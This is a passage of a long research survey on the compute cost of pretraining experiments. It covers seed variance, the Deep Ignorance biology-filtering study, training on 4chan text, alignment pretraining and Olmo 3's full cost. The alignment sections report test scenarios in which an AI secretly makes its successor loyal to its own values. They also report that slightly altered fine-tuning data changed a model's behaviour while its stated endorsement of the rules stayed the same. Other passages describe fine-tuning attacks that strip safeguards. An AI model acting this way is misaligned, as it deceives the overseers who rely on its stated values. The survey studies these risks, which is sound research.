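| 2 points | 3 | 17 |
| 1 point | 6 | 64 |

In the middle row with the high σ, the experiment needs 17 seeds per arm, which means 34 runs instead of two and 17 times the training cost. With only one run per arm, the better arm would appear worse 24% of the time.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or about 7 × 10²⁰ operations for a 1B DataDecide run. An H100 that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about 500 hours. DataDecide actually used far more GPU time. Dividing its 820,000 GPU hours among the runs in proportion to their operations gives roughly 7,000 hours for each 1B run. This is probably an overestimate, because small models use large processors inefficiently and so took up more of the total than their share of the operations.

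If a GPU-hour costs $2, one run per arm costs between $2,000 and $28,000, and 17 runs per arm cost between $34,000 and $476,000. Testing for a one-point difference would raise the cost to between $128,000 and $1.8 million. These figures exclude post-training, which the team would have to repeat for every model if the test concerns refusals.

Researchers can save compute by giving both arms the same seeds and comparing them pair by pair. This helps only if a seed shifts both arms' results in the same direction, and the reruns by Chang and colleagues suggest that sharing a seed makes little difference. They can also branch both arms from one checkpoint, as the Pythia team did in its pronoun experiment. The arms then share most of their history, but the experiment tests only a late change in the data.

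Public suites offer another saving, because their models can serve as the control arm. With m existing controls and n new models, the standard error is σ√(1/m + 1/n), so the number of controls limits how small a difference can be reliably detected, however many new models are trained. DataDecide has three 1B models for each recipe, which puts the limit at 2.8σ/√3, or 1.6σ. With ten controls the limit falls to 0.9σ. To detect a difference of 1.5σ, seven new runs and ten free controls would be as effective as about sixteen runs from scratch. PolyPythias has the ten seeds, but its largest model has 410M parameters, which is too small for many safety questions. A ten-seed set of 1B models would be a modest purchase that many later experiments could share.

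### One large run or many small ones

If the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, the compute needed for a run grows with the square of the model's size. The 34 runs at 1B in the example would need about as much compute as two runs at 4B, one for each arm. A funder has to choose between a more certain result about a small model and a less certain result about a larger one.

Some behaviours can only be studied in larger models. If no 1B model can carry out a task, or pick up a habit from a few rare documents, training 34 of them will only confirm that. A single large run can show that a behaviour is possible, and other researchers can study its checkpoints for years.

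Large models may also vary less between seeds, which would weaken the case for repeating their training runs. One run per arm is enough to detect a two-point difference if σ at 4B is 0.1 points, as the figures in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* suggest, but it shows very little if σ is still 2. The paper's figures come from three seeds and are averages over many questions, so they are weak evidence that a rare behaviour would vary as little between seeds.

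Small runs, on the other hand, let researchers vary many things at once. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, divided a web corpus into 24 topics and trained 512 models of 30M parameters on different mixtures of them. They then fitted a linear model

score ≈ β₁π₁ + β₂π₂ + … + β₂₄π₂₄

where πₖ is the share of topic k in the mixture and βₖ estimates how much that topic contributes. Such a design doesn't need repeated seeds for each mixture, because the regression averages the noise over all 512 runs. It works best when each topic is either absent or at its maximum share, since mixtures that resemble one another reveal little about any one topic. All 512 runs together took roughly half the computing of one of the 1B models that the team trained afterwards.

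In a finer version with 288 classes of text, the linear model fitted to 30M runs also predicted the ranking of results for 60M and 100M models, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. Baniecki and colleagues optimised for benchmarks and loss on ordinary text. A safety team could instead estimate which classes of documents raise the rate of a harmful behaviour, provided 30M or 100M models show some measurable sign of it.

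This makes small runs the better thing to fund first when a behaviour is measurable in small models, followed by a pair of larger runs to check whether the effect survives. Most teams train each version once and repeat only what their computing budget allows. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) rests mainly on single runs because computing was limited, but it uses three seeds for the 3B configuration that mattered most to its conclusions. One of the benefits being studied, better recall of exact text, appeared in two of those seeds and reversed slightly in the third.

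For larger experiments, the most important unknown is σ at 7 billion parameters and above. Van der Wal and colleagues note that in 2024 another group trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B design, each with a different seed and on 210 billion tokens, but had not released the checkpoints. Publishing them would allow a good estimate of σ at that size and cost far less than training ten more models.

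## Deep Ignorance and alignment pretraining: testing safety measures in the training data

In 2025 and early 2026, three teams pretrained language models to test whether changing the training text can make a model safer. One team removed documents on hazardous biology, another added stories about well-behaved or misbehaving AI systems, and the third added abusive forum posts. The first two used the architecture of Pythia-6.9B and the third used the design of the 1B OLMo model, both from earlier open releases.

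### Filtering hazardous biology out of the corpus

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train away the refusals it learned in post-training, often within a few hundred updates. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never been trained on the dangerous information would resist such tampering for longer. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

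Their filter has two stages. The first flagged every training document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. A language model had extracted terms from about 15,000 papers on the target topics, and the team kept the ones that are much more common in those papers than in other biology. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents checked the flagged documents and unflagged those it classified as harmless. Applying both stages to the whole corpus took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

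The word search alone caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The team therefore compared two filters. Both used only the word search on the pretraining text, which removed 8.42% of documents. The strong filter also used only the word search on the mid-training text, while the weak filter used the classifier to restore harmless documents there.

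Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training text. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, to keep the length of training the same for every model. The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test made up of harmless questions on topics close to dangerous ones.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
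| Mid-training documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer rated separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU (general exam) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

Guessing scores 25% on WMDP-Bio, so only the margin above 25% suggests knowledge. The share of that margin that a filter removes is

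share removed = 1 − (filtered score − 25) / (unfiltered score − 25)

For the multiple-choice version, this gives 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one. When the models rated each answer without seeing the others, the shares were 100% and 84%. Test-taking tricks may explain part of the gap between the two formats. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team had dropped 405 items that three other models answered correctly without reading the question, but subtler cues may remain. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised filtered and unfiltered models alike by about two points, which suggests that the filtered models were not simply unused to the format.

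The team trained only one unfiltered control, so seed variance is a concern here too. But they also tried two other combinations of filters, and all four filtered models scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the multiple-choice version. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop of six to nine points in all four. The small differences in general ability are harder to interpret. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and filtering out biology text should not have caused that gain.

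### How long the ignorance lasts

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of papers on the target topics, for about 10,000 updates. The models still showed substantial resistance. The team estimates that earlier post-training safeguards could withstand less than a tenth as much further training. Training on Wikipedia articles did not give the filtered models the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

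The obstacle is small in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred updates can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be the bottleneck, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum includes the test questions, so the text alone would cost less.

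Filtering also fails when the information is in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer from a paper's abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. A filtered model connected to a search engine could find the missing information in the same way. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give trusted users access to a restricted library and everyone else only the filtered model.

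The team also tried to make the models harder to teach by rewriting the hazardous papers to contain false information and adding them to mid-training. The false papers brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and training on them often raised the models' scores on the hazard test.

The durability result may not hold for other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text and found that others could reverse the filtering at relatively low cost. The researchers withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code because of the result's implications. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed from the training data. Safety experiments of this kind can therefore be less than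 fully open.

### What filtering cannot do

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, August 2026) reviews the evidence on filtering and concludes that it works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on general habits such as toxicity. OpenAI's attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, was ineffective, but developers publish so little about their filters that the reason is hard to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering works better on broad domains than on narrow behaviours, but it relies on *Deep Ignorance* for the claim about broad domains. The August review shares its two lead authors with *Deep Ignorance*, so neither source independently confirms that paper's results.

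Companies also filter their training data, but often for other purposes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most leading developers do some basic data filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from November 2026, in which Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and left detection of individual harms for future versions. Such a filter would remove little material on hazardous biology.

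Researchers are also trying to make the removal more precise. One approach is to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise useful documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead confines the unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training so that the developer can delete them. The paper tests this on models of 64 million and 254 million parameters, using Spanish and general biology as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. It predicts that, as with filtering, a model could still use the removed information if it were supplied in the prompt.

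O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the record is mixed because dangerous expertise consists of precise facts in a small share of documents, which can be removed, while rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no special knowledge and can be learned almost anywhere in the training data. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour to recognise what it should avoid.

### Adding toxic text to make toxicity easier to remove

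Four Harvard researchers tested that last idea directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained 1B-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They varied the posts' share from 0% to 25% of the total in five-point steps and trained two models, with different random seeds, at each level.

Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length one, the team defines its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

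E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

An entanglement of zero means that engineers could turn the concept up or down without affecting any other. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve concepts, a concept's entanglement fell as it became more common in the training data. By analogy, a model trained on little abusive text should represent toxicity in a way that is poorly separated from other concepts, and suppressing it should do more damage to those other concepts.

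The team used steering to suppress toxicity. They found directions associated with toxicity in 30 of the model's attention heads and shifted the activations away from those directions as the model generated text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. The loss column shows how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and lower loss is better.

| | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
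|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before steering and much less toxic after it. Stronger steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean model, so the fairest comparison is at similar loss. With weak steering, the 4chan model had lower toxicity and lower loss than the clean model had with medium steering. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

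The same pattern appeared after preference training, with toxicity of 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the 10% model. It barely appeared after supervised fine-tuning, where the scores were 39.27 and 37.62. Under an automated attack on the steered models, the clean model gave harmful answers to 46% of 200 prompts and the 10% model to 38.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant so that any harm could not be due to less clean text. As a result, the models trained with 4chan posts saw more text overall. Training another set of models with extra clean text would have shown how much of the effect came from the additional training.

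### Alignment pretraining: what models read about AI

Deceiving one's developers or resisting shutdown is also more a habit than a body of facts. Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems doing such things, in fiction and in safety research. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether a model trained on such text becomes more likely to act the same way. Three of the six authors worked at Geodesic Research, a safety group in Cambridge.

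The alignment pretraining study compared four 6.9B models. The control started from the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* checkpoint. For the filtered model, the team removed most text about AI, which cut 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two models trained on all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training. One model's documents described AI systems choosing badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described them choosing well.

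The test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can follow the official specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the current system's values. The team wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 of the questions and none for the remaining 1,503.

| Model | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, other questions |
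|---|---|---|
| Control | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random answers would score 50%, so the control's 45% does not show a strong tendency to misbehave, and the increase to 51% only reaches the level of guessing. The drop to 9% is much more convincing, although each question had on average about 2,800 matching documents of each kind, which comes close to teaching the answers. The questions without matching documents are better evidence, and misaligned answers to those fell from 40% to 6%. But the same AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, so the effect could still be narrower than it looks.

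Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical post-training with data from Olmo 3. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the control chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on documents showing AI behaving well did so 9% of the time. The model trained on documents showing AI misbehaving also chose it less often than the control. This fits the 4chan result, as early exposure to bad examples may have made the behaviour easier to train away. Adding the documents showing misbehaviour only near the end of training could instead cause a lasting increase in misaligned behaviour.

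Because of the cost, the team trained each model with only one seed, and their error bars reflect only variation across eight prompt wordings. They cite research on seeds to argue that training is fairly stable. But PolyPythias found that individual answers and bias scores were much less stable than averages, so the small differences remain doubtful. Ordinary seed variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 34 or 36 points.

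Average scores on seven benchmarks also fell by two to four points, which Tice and colleagues describe as minor. But the model given documents about well-behaved AI throughout training scored 11 points lower on two of the seven, a science exam and a test of physical common sense. In a separate test, the added documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

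### Later tests on existing models

Researchers at Arcadia Impact and Resolution have since tested the approach on larger models without pretraining any. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) started from open-weight models with 12 to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter of fairness rules or pick the cheapest crew.

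The experiment had three steps:

1. The team trained each model on synthetic documents describing clerks who follow the charter, mixed with ordinary text from Olmo 3's mid-training data.
2. They taught it to follow instructions, again with data from Olmo 3.
3. They fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the cheapest price led to the same choice.

They then gave the model cases where the two motives conflict. After 190 million tokens of midtraining, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the team changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the changed model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an interview would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

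Models also had trouble following rules they had read about but never practised. Midtraining raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27B model. In a 26B model, replacing imitation with reinforcement learning, without step-by-step reasoning, cut the charter's effect from 34 points to 8. Most conditions were run with only one seed and the task is artificial, but the 2% result appeared across model sizes and amounts of midtraining.

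These findings are compatible with the earlier success. The post-training data that Tice and colleagues used dealt mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests, so it rarely touched on the deception and power-seeking covered by their synthetic documents. Commercial post-training may well reward a model for behaviour that contradicts its pretraining data.

Company researchers have reached different conclusions about whether the effects last. According to Baines and colleagues, an OpenAI team found in March 2026 that the effects tend to disappear during training for reasoning, while an Anthropic team reported in May that its effects could survive reinforcement learning. Outsiders cannot tell whether the difference comes from the documents, the models or the later training. Another follow-up, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), applies the method to compassion for animals. It compares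 documents with question-and-answer pairs of similar content, which should help separate the effect of format from the effect of content.

### What the runs cost, and which questions needed them

The three pretraining experiments differ greatly in price.

| | GPU-hours per pretrained model | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Who provided the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | About 15,600 | $31,000 | A $476,000 computing contract for all pretraining runs; CoreWeave donated GPUs for building the filters |
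| Tice and colleagues | About 20,000 | $40,000 | The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, Cambridge Inference and Lindley Lentati |
| Li and colleagues | Under 192 | Under $400 | Harvard's Kempner Institute |

The *Deep Ignorance* contract shows how much of a project's cost an estimate based on final runs can miss. The team released models from four pretraining runs and eight mid-training runs. At the efficiency they report, these runs took about 68,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $136,000 at $2 per hour, less than a third of the contract. A higher hourly price, failed runs and idle time could account for the rest. The acknowledgements do not list the contract's funder. A Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship partly supported the lead author, and the UK AI Security Institute contributed several researchers.

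Nobody could have answered the main question of *Deep Ignorance* by adapting an existing open-weight model. Such a model has already been trained on the hazardous papers, and the available methods for removing that knowledge worked less well than filtering. Follow-up work is cheaper because the models are public. One of them was trained on data from a lighter filter that removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents, so other researchers can study how much needs to be removed.

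Only some tests of alignment pretraining require pretraining a model again. The team had to do so to learn whether ordinary writing about AI affects a model, because they needed to remove that writing from the training data. But adding good examples to a finished base model worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the model trained on them from the start gave 13.2% misaligned answers, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on them only in an extra billion tokens at the end. Judging by the full run, that extra stage would take around 40 GPU-hours. Baines and colleagues could therefore test much larger models without pretraining, with grants from Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Even so, they relied on Olmo 3's data for two of their three steps.

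The 4chan experiment falls between the two. Further training an existing model on toxic posts would have been a reasonable first test, but existing models have already been trained on unknown amounts of abusive text, and the comparison needed a model trained on almost none. Training models of this size from scratch was affordable, since all twelve together took at most about 2,300 GPU-hours, or under $5,000.

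The clearest need for new pretraining is to learn whether filtering still works in larger models. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem because larger models may learn more from the few documents that a filter misses. The finding that only larger models reliably learned rare tasks makes that worry more plausible. A matched pair of 32B models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, would test this directly. With the same token count (550 billion) and efficiency, training the pair would take about 146,000 GPU-hours, or just under $300,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

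## Olmo 3: the full cost of a 32-billion-parameter model

Each model in that proposed 32B pair would train on 550 billion tokens. Olmo 3 32B used ten times as many in pretraining alone. Ai2 put the cost of training Olmo 3 32B at $2.75 million, which is roughly what it would cost to train it again. A later count of the GPU-hours used for the whole Olmo 3 series, which also includes a 7B model, comes to about $16.7 million at the same hourly price, excluding salaries. That total is closer to what it cost to work out how to train the 32B model.

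### From parameters and tokens to dollars

Of the six or so operations that training takes per parameter per token, two process the token and four work out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, this gives

operations ≈ 6 · N · D

Chip makers state a peak speed for each processor, but training reaches only part of it. That fraction is the utilisation. With speed measured in operations per second,

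GPU-hours ≈ 6 · N · D / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost ≈ GPU-hours × hourly price

For the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B, N is 32 billion parameters and D is 5.5 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Ai2 reports a utilisation of 41%, or about 406 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the run would take about 723,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.45 million at $2 an hour.

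Ai2 also reports the speed directly, as 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU, which gives 779,000 GPU-hours, about 8% more than the formula. The difference probably comes from the attention layers, because the factor of six ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another. The actual run took nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, a total of 977,000 GPU-hours, because crashes and other engineering problems kept it from running at full speed. Anyone using the formula to plan a run of this size should add at least a third.

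### What the $2.75 million covers

Ai2 based its own figure on elapsed time. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first 32B reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s:

56 × 24 × 1,024 ≈ 1.38 million GPU-hours

1.38 million × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

This method includes costs that the formula misses. It counts the whole cluster during the first nine and a half days, when pretraining used only half of it. It also counts nine days of post-training, worth about $440,000. During that time the team tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 GPUs. Preference training took several days because the cluster was unstable, although a full set of runs needs only about 18 hours. Reinforcement learning took five days, at least one of which was lost to similar problems.

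The $2.75 million figure leaves out most of the research, because Ai2 worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before quickly applying it to the 32B model. It also excludes the 7B models and the 32B model that answers without step-by-step reasoning. After the first release, Ai2 continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the strongest model in the series. That added about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000.

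### The experiments behind the final runs

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates the environmental impact of Olmo 3 by counting the GPU-hours and electricity used at each stage. Development includes searches for good settings, failed runs and experiments with different data. All the hours in the table are for H100s in one Texas cluster, so the same price applies throughout.

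| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development share | Total at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% | $8.1 million |
| Mid-training, long-context training and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% | $5.0 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% | $0.6 million |
| Preference training | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% | $0.1 million |
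| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 91.8% | $2.8 million |
| All stages | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 82.2% | $16.7 million |

The pretraining experiments used enough GPU-hours to pretrain the 7B model almost twelve more times. Experiments made up an even larger share of mid-training. The final mid-training runs took little compute, but the team used 2.4 million GPU-hours, largely to find out which data to use in them. Reinforcement learning, including experiments, took nearly as much compute as all the final runs in the series combined.

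Much of the expense of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to reason step by step. Beyond the stages they share, the 32B reasoning model needed about 97,000 GPU-hours of post-training and the ordinary 32B model about 7,000. At $2 an hour, that is $193,000 and $14,000. The reasoning model's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated its weights spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for them. The formula 6 · N · D doesn't predict this cost, because most of the work is generating text. Researchers who want to study how training shapes a model's reasoning will need the more expensive reasoning training.

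Development used only about half of the computing for an earlier group of Ai2 models, whose training was mostly pretraining. The higher share for Olmo 3 seems typical of current practice. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu of the research group Epoch AI that final runs make up 10 to 23% of spending on research computing at three major AI companies, compared with 18% for Olmo 3. Denain and Wu worked from company finances instead of measured hours, so the two results are reasonably independent, although the companies' figures may include other kinds of research.

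Ai2 also used Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate synthetic training data and to discard prompts that were too easy. Morrison and colleagues report that this took 4.87 million hours on AMD MI250X chips, counting each chip's two processors separately. Each processor used about 200 watts, compared with 600 for an H100, so these hours can't simply be added to the others. If electricity use is a fair guide to the amount of work done, they correspond to about 1.6 million H100-hours, worth $3.2 million at $2 an hour. That conversion is crude, but a team without access to a public supercomputer would have to budget a similar amount or reuse the data that Ai2 released.

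### What a GPU-hour costs in late 2026

Two dollars an hour may now be too low for an H100. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists prices from a public rental platform on 16 August 2026, when an A100 cost $1.79 an hour and an H200 cost $4.00. The list doesn't include the H100, but its price on the platform was probably between the two, because it is much faster than the older A100 and has the same computing speed as the H200 but less memory.

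The H100-hours used for Olmo 3 would cost $25 million at $3 an hour and $33 million at $4. Customers who reserve a thousand GPUs for months can usually negotiate a discount on public prices, so $2 an hour may still be possible. A funder should get a quote before relying on any of these prices.

### Staff, evaluation and storage

Neither Ai2 nor Morrison and colleagues give staff, storage or hosting costs, so the figures for these are rough estimates.

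Staff is by far the largest item. Ai2's technical report lists 30 core contributors and 37 other authors. If each core contributor spent one year on Olmo 3 at a full cost of $200,000 to $400,000, staff cost between $6 million and $12 million. Some core contributors were university students, who cost less, but the estimate leaves out the other 37 authors. A lab that had to match company salaries would pay more.

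The GPU-hours may already include some or all of the evaluation. In *LinMix*, the data-mixing study with about 7,000 small models, evaluation added about 7% to the cost of training, judging by Baniecki and colleagues' figures. The same share of Olmo 3's computing would cost $1.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour or $2.3 million at $4. Reasoning models could cost more to evaluate because their answers are so long.

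Storing the checkpoints is cheap by comparison. If Ai2 saved the weights every 1,000 updates, as it did for Olmicro, pretraining would produce about 690 checkpoints of 64 gigabytes each for the 32B model and 1,480 of 14 gigabytes each for the 7B model. Storing all of them, about 65 terabytes, would cost about $16,000 a year at $20 per terabyte per month. Keeping the optimizer state as well would raise this to just under $100,000. A public demonstration on one eight-GPU server would cost another $140,000 to $280,000 a year.

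| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | $3.0 million | $5.9 million | Measured GPU-hours at $2 and $4 |
| Development | $13.7 million | $27.4 million | Measured GPU-hours at $2 and $4 |
| Synthetic data | $3.2 million | $6.5 million | Estimate based on electricity use |
| Evaluation not already counted | $0 | $2.3 million | Estimate of up to 7% of computing |
| Staff | $6 million | $12 million | Estimate of 30 person-years |
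| Storage and a demonstration for a year | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | Estimate |
| Total | About $26 million | About $55 million | |

More than 60% of each total comes from measured GPU-hours, so the main uncertainty in that part is the price per GPU-hour. In both columns, the full cost is about nine times the cost of the final runs. Morrison and colleagues suggest that developers who can't publish a detailed account should at least report the ratio of their development cost to their final training cost. For Olmo 3, that ratio is 4.6 when measured in GPU-hours.

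### Final-run costs from small models to large ones

Most published training costs include only the final run, and even those don't all include the same expenses. In the table, an hour on an H100 or GH200 costs $2 to $4. A GH200 contains a GPU of the same generation as the H100.

| Model | Processor-hours | Cost | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1B run in LinMix | 233 (GH200) | $470 to $930 | One pretraining run on 32 billion tokens |
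| Puro-2B, smaller budget | 14,262 (RTX 5090) | $4,370 | Pretraining on 919 billion tokens, with the cost of owning the GPUs spread over five years |
| Puro-2B, best model | 22,514 (RTX 5090) | $6,890 | The same, on 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Olmicro 2.7B | About 21,500 (B300) | $86,000 at the H200's price, probably more | About a week of training on 128 GPUs |
| Olmo 3 7B | 261,000 (H100) | $0.5 million to $1.0 million | Final runs at every stage, for both the reasoning and the ordinary model |
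| Olmo 3 32B | 1,225,000 (H100) | $2.4 million to $4.9 million | The same |
| DeepSeek V3 | About 2.8 million (H800) if the price was $2 | $5.576 million | Training hours converted to dollars at a market price |

The Puro-2B figures are the easiest to misread. Luo and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, wanted to show that a small lab can pretrain a useful model. Their best model comes close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight model from 2024, on 15 benchmarks. They define its cost as the price of running the finished recipe once, and they state that this excludes data preparation, trial models, failed runs, post-training, evaluation, labour, storage and networking.

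The team also used an unusually low hourly price. The RTX 5090 is a consumer graphics card, and Nvidia's licence terms limit its use in data centres, so hardly any public platform rents it out. The team calculated its price of $0.31 an hour by spreading hardware and electricity costs over five years. Judging by peak speed alone, the same computing would cost about 2.7 times as much on H200s at $4 an hour, or nearly $19,000 for the best model. The team also modified the GPU drivers to speed up communication, and the licence prevented it from publishing the details of one change. Yanfu Investments, an investment company, provided GPUs. Another lab could follow the recipe but would probably pay more than $6,890.

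DeepSeek's $5.576 million became the best-known training cost in the field. Ai2 cites it as an example of a single dollar figure that poorly represents the resources a model needs. The figure converts GPU-hours to dollars, so it can't include salaries. DeepSeek V3 is much larger than Olmo 3 32B, but it uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. N in the formula then counts only the parameters that process a given token, which helps explain how DeepSeek V3 could cost only about twice as much to train.

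A funder who budgeted for a new model series from figures like these would run out of money long before the final run. At $2 per GPU-hour, $3 million would cover Olmo 3's final runs but less than a quarter of the earlier development computing. University projects can also use far more computing than a single run requires. One 1B run in LinMix took 233 GPU-hours, but Baniecki and colleagues estimate that the whole project used about 51,000. About a third of that went to preliminary work, failed jobs and other computing outside the reported experiments.

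Olmo 3's development also produced the datasets that safety researchers have since used to train and test other models, and a set of benchmarks designed to give useful results on small models. A funder who values these should count them as part of what the development money bought, since paying for the final run alone would not have produced them.

### Whether the next run costs less

Repeating a training run costs much less than developing the recipe for it. Anyone can download Olmo 3's data, code and settings and pretrain the 7B model again for about $470,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, or the 32B model for about $2.1 million. The cost of the final run, plus a margin for mistakes, is therefore a sensible starting budget for an experiment that changes one thing and keeps the rest. That margin can be large, since the *Deep Ignorance* computing contract was worth far more than its released runs cost.

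Many experiments can also start from a public checkpoint. One pass of mid-training on the 32B model takes about 14,500 GPU-hours and costs $29,000 to $58,000. Repeating the preference training and reinforcement learning of the reasoning model costs $193,000 to $386,000. A team could rerun one of these stages with another random seed, without paying for pretraining, to test whether a behaviour introduced at that stage appears again.

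New hardware and better methods also lower the price of final runs. The formula suggests that each B300 performed about 1,100 trillion useful operations per second when training Olmicro 2.7B, nearly three times as many as each H100 did for Olmo 3 32B. The ratio is approximate because the models have different designs and Ai2 gives the training time only as about a week. If the ratio holds, a B300 saves money when it rents for less than about three times the price of an H100.

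At the 2B scale, Luo and colleagues estimate that 8-bit arithmetic cut the cost of training by a factor of about 1.3, after allowing for a slight loss in quality. Ordering the data from lower to higher quality and averaging several late checkpoints matched the performance of a plain version of the recipe costing 2.4 times as much. They measured each saving against its own baseline, so the factors can't be multiplied.

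Small models already show the effect of such improvements. Olmicro 2.7B performs about as well on Ai2's benchmarks as SmolLM3 3B, an open model from 2025. Luo and colleagues estimate that reproducing SmolLM3 3B would cost $719,000. Olmicro's final run would cost $172,000, even if a B300 cost $8 an hour.

Shared code helps with larger models as well. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ai2 rebuilt its training software for mixture-of-experts models. The older version slowed down as the team added experts because it had to store and update the extra parameters, even though each token needed almost the same amount of computing. The new version handled models with up to 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 B300 GPUs. Another lab that adopts it avoids much of that engineering work but still has to find a good data recipe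 and settings for its own model.

Reusing earlier work has not made successive Ai2 generations cheaper. Ai2 started from Olmo 2's code and recipe, but larger models, longer inputs and reasoning all needed new experiments. Morrison and colleagues estimate that developing Olmo 3 caused roughly eight times the carbon emissions of the earlier group of models, and they expect the share of computing used for development to keep rising as training gains more stages.

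## Ai2 in 2026: a nonprofit loses the leaders of its model training

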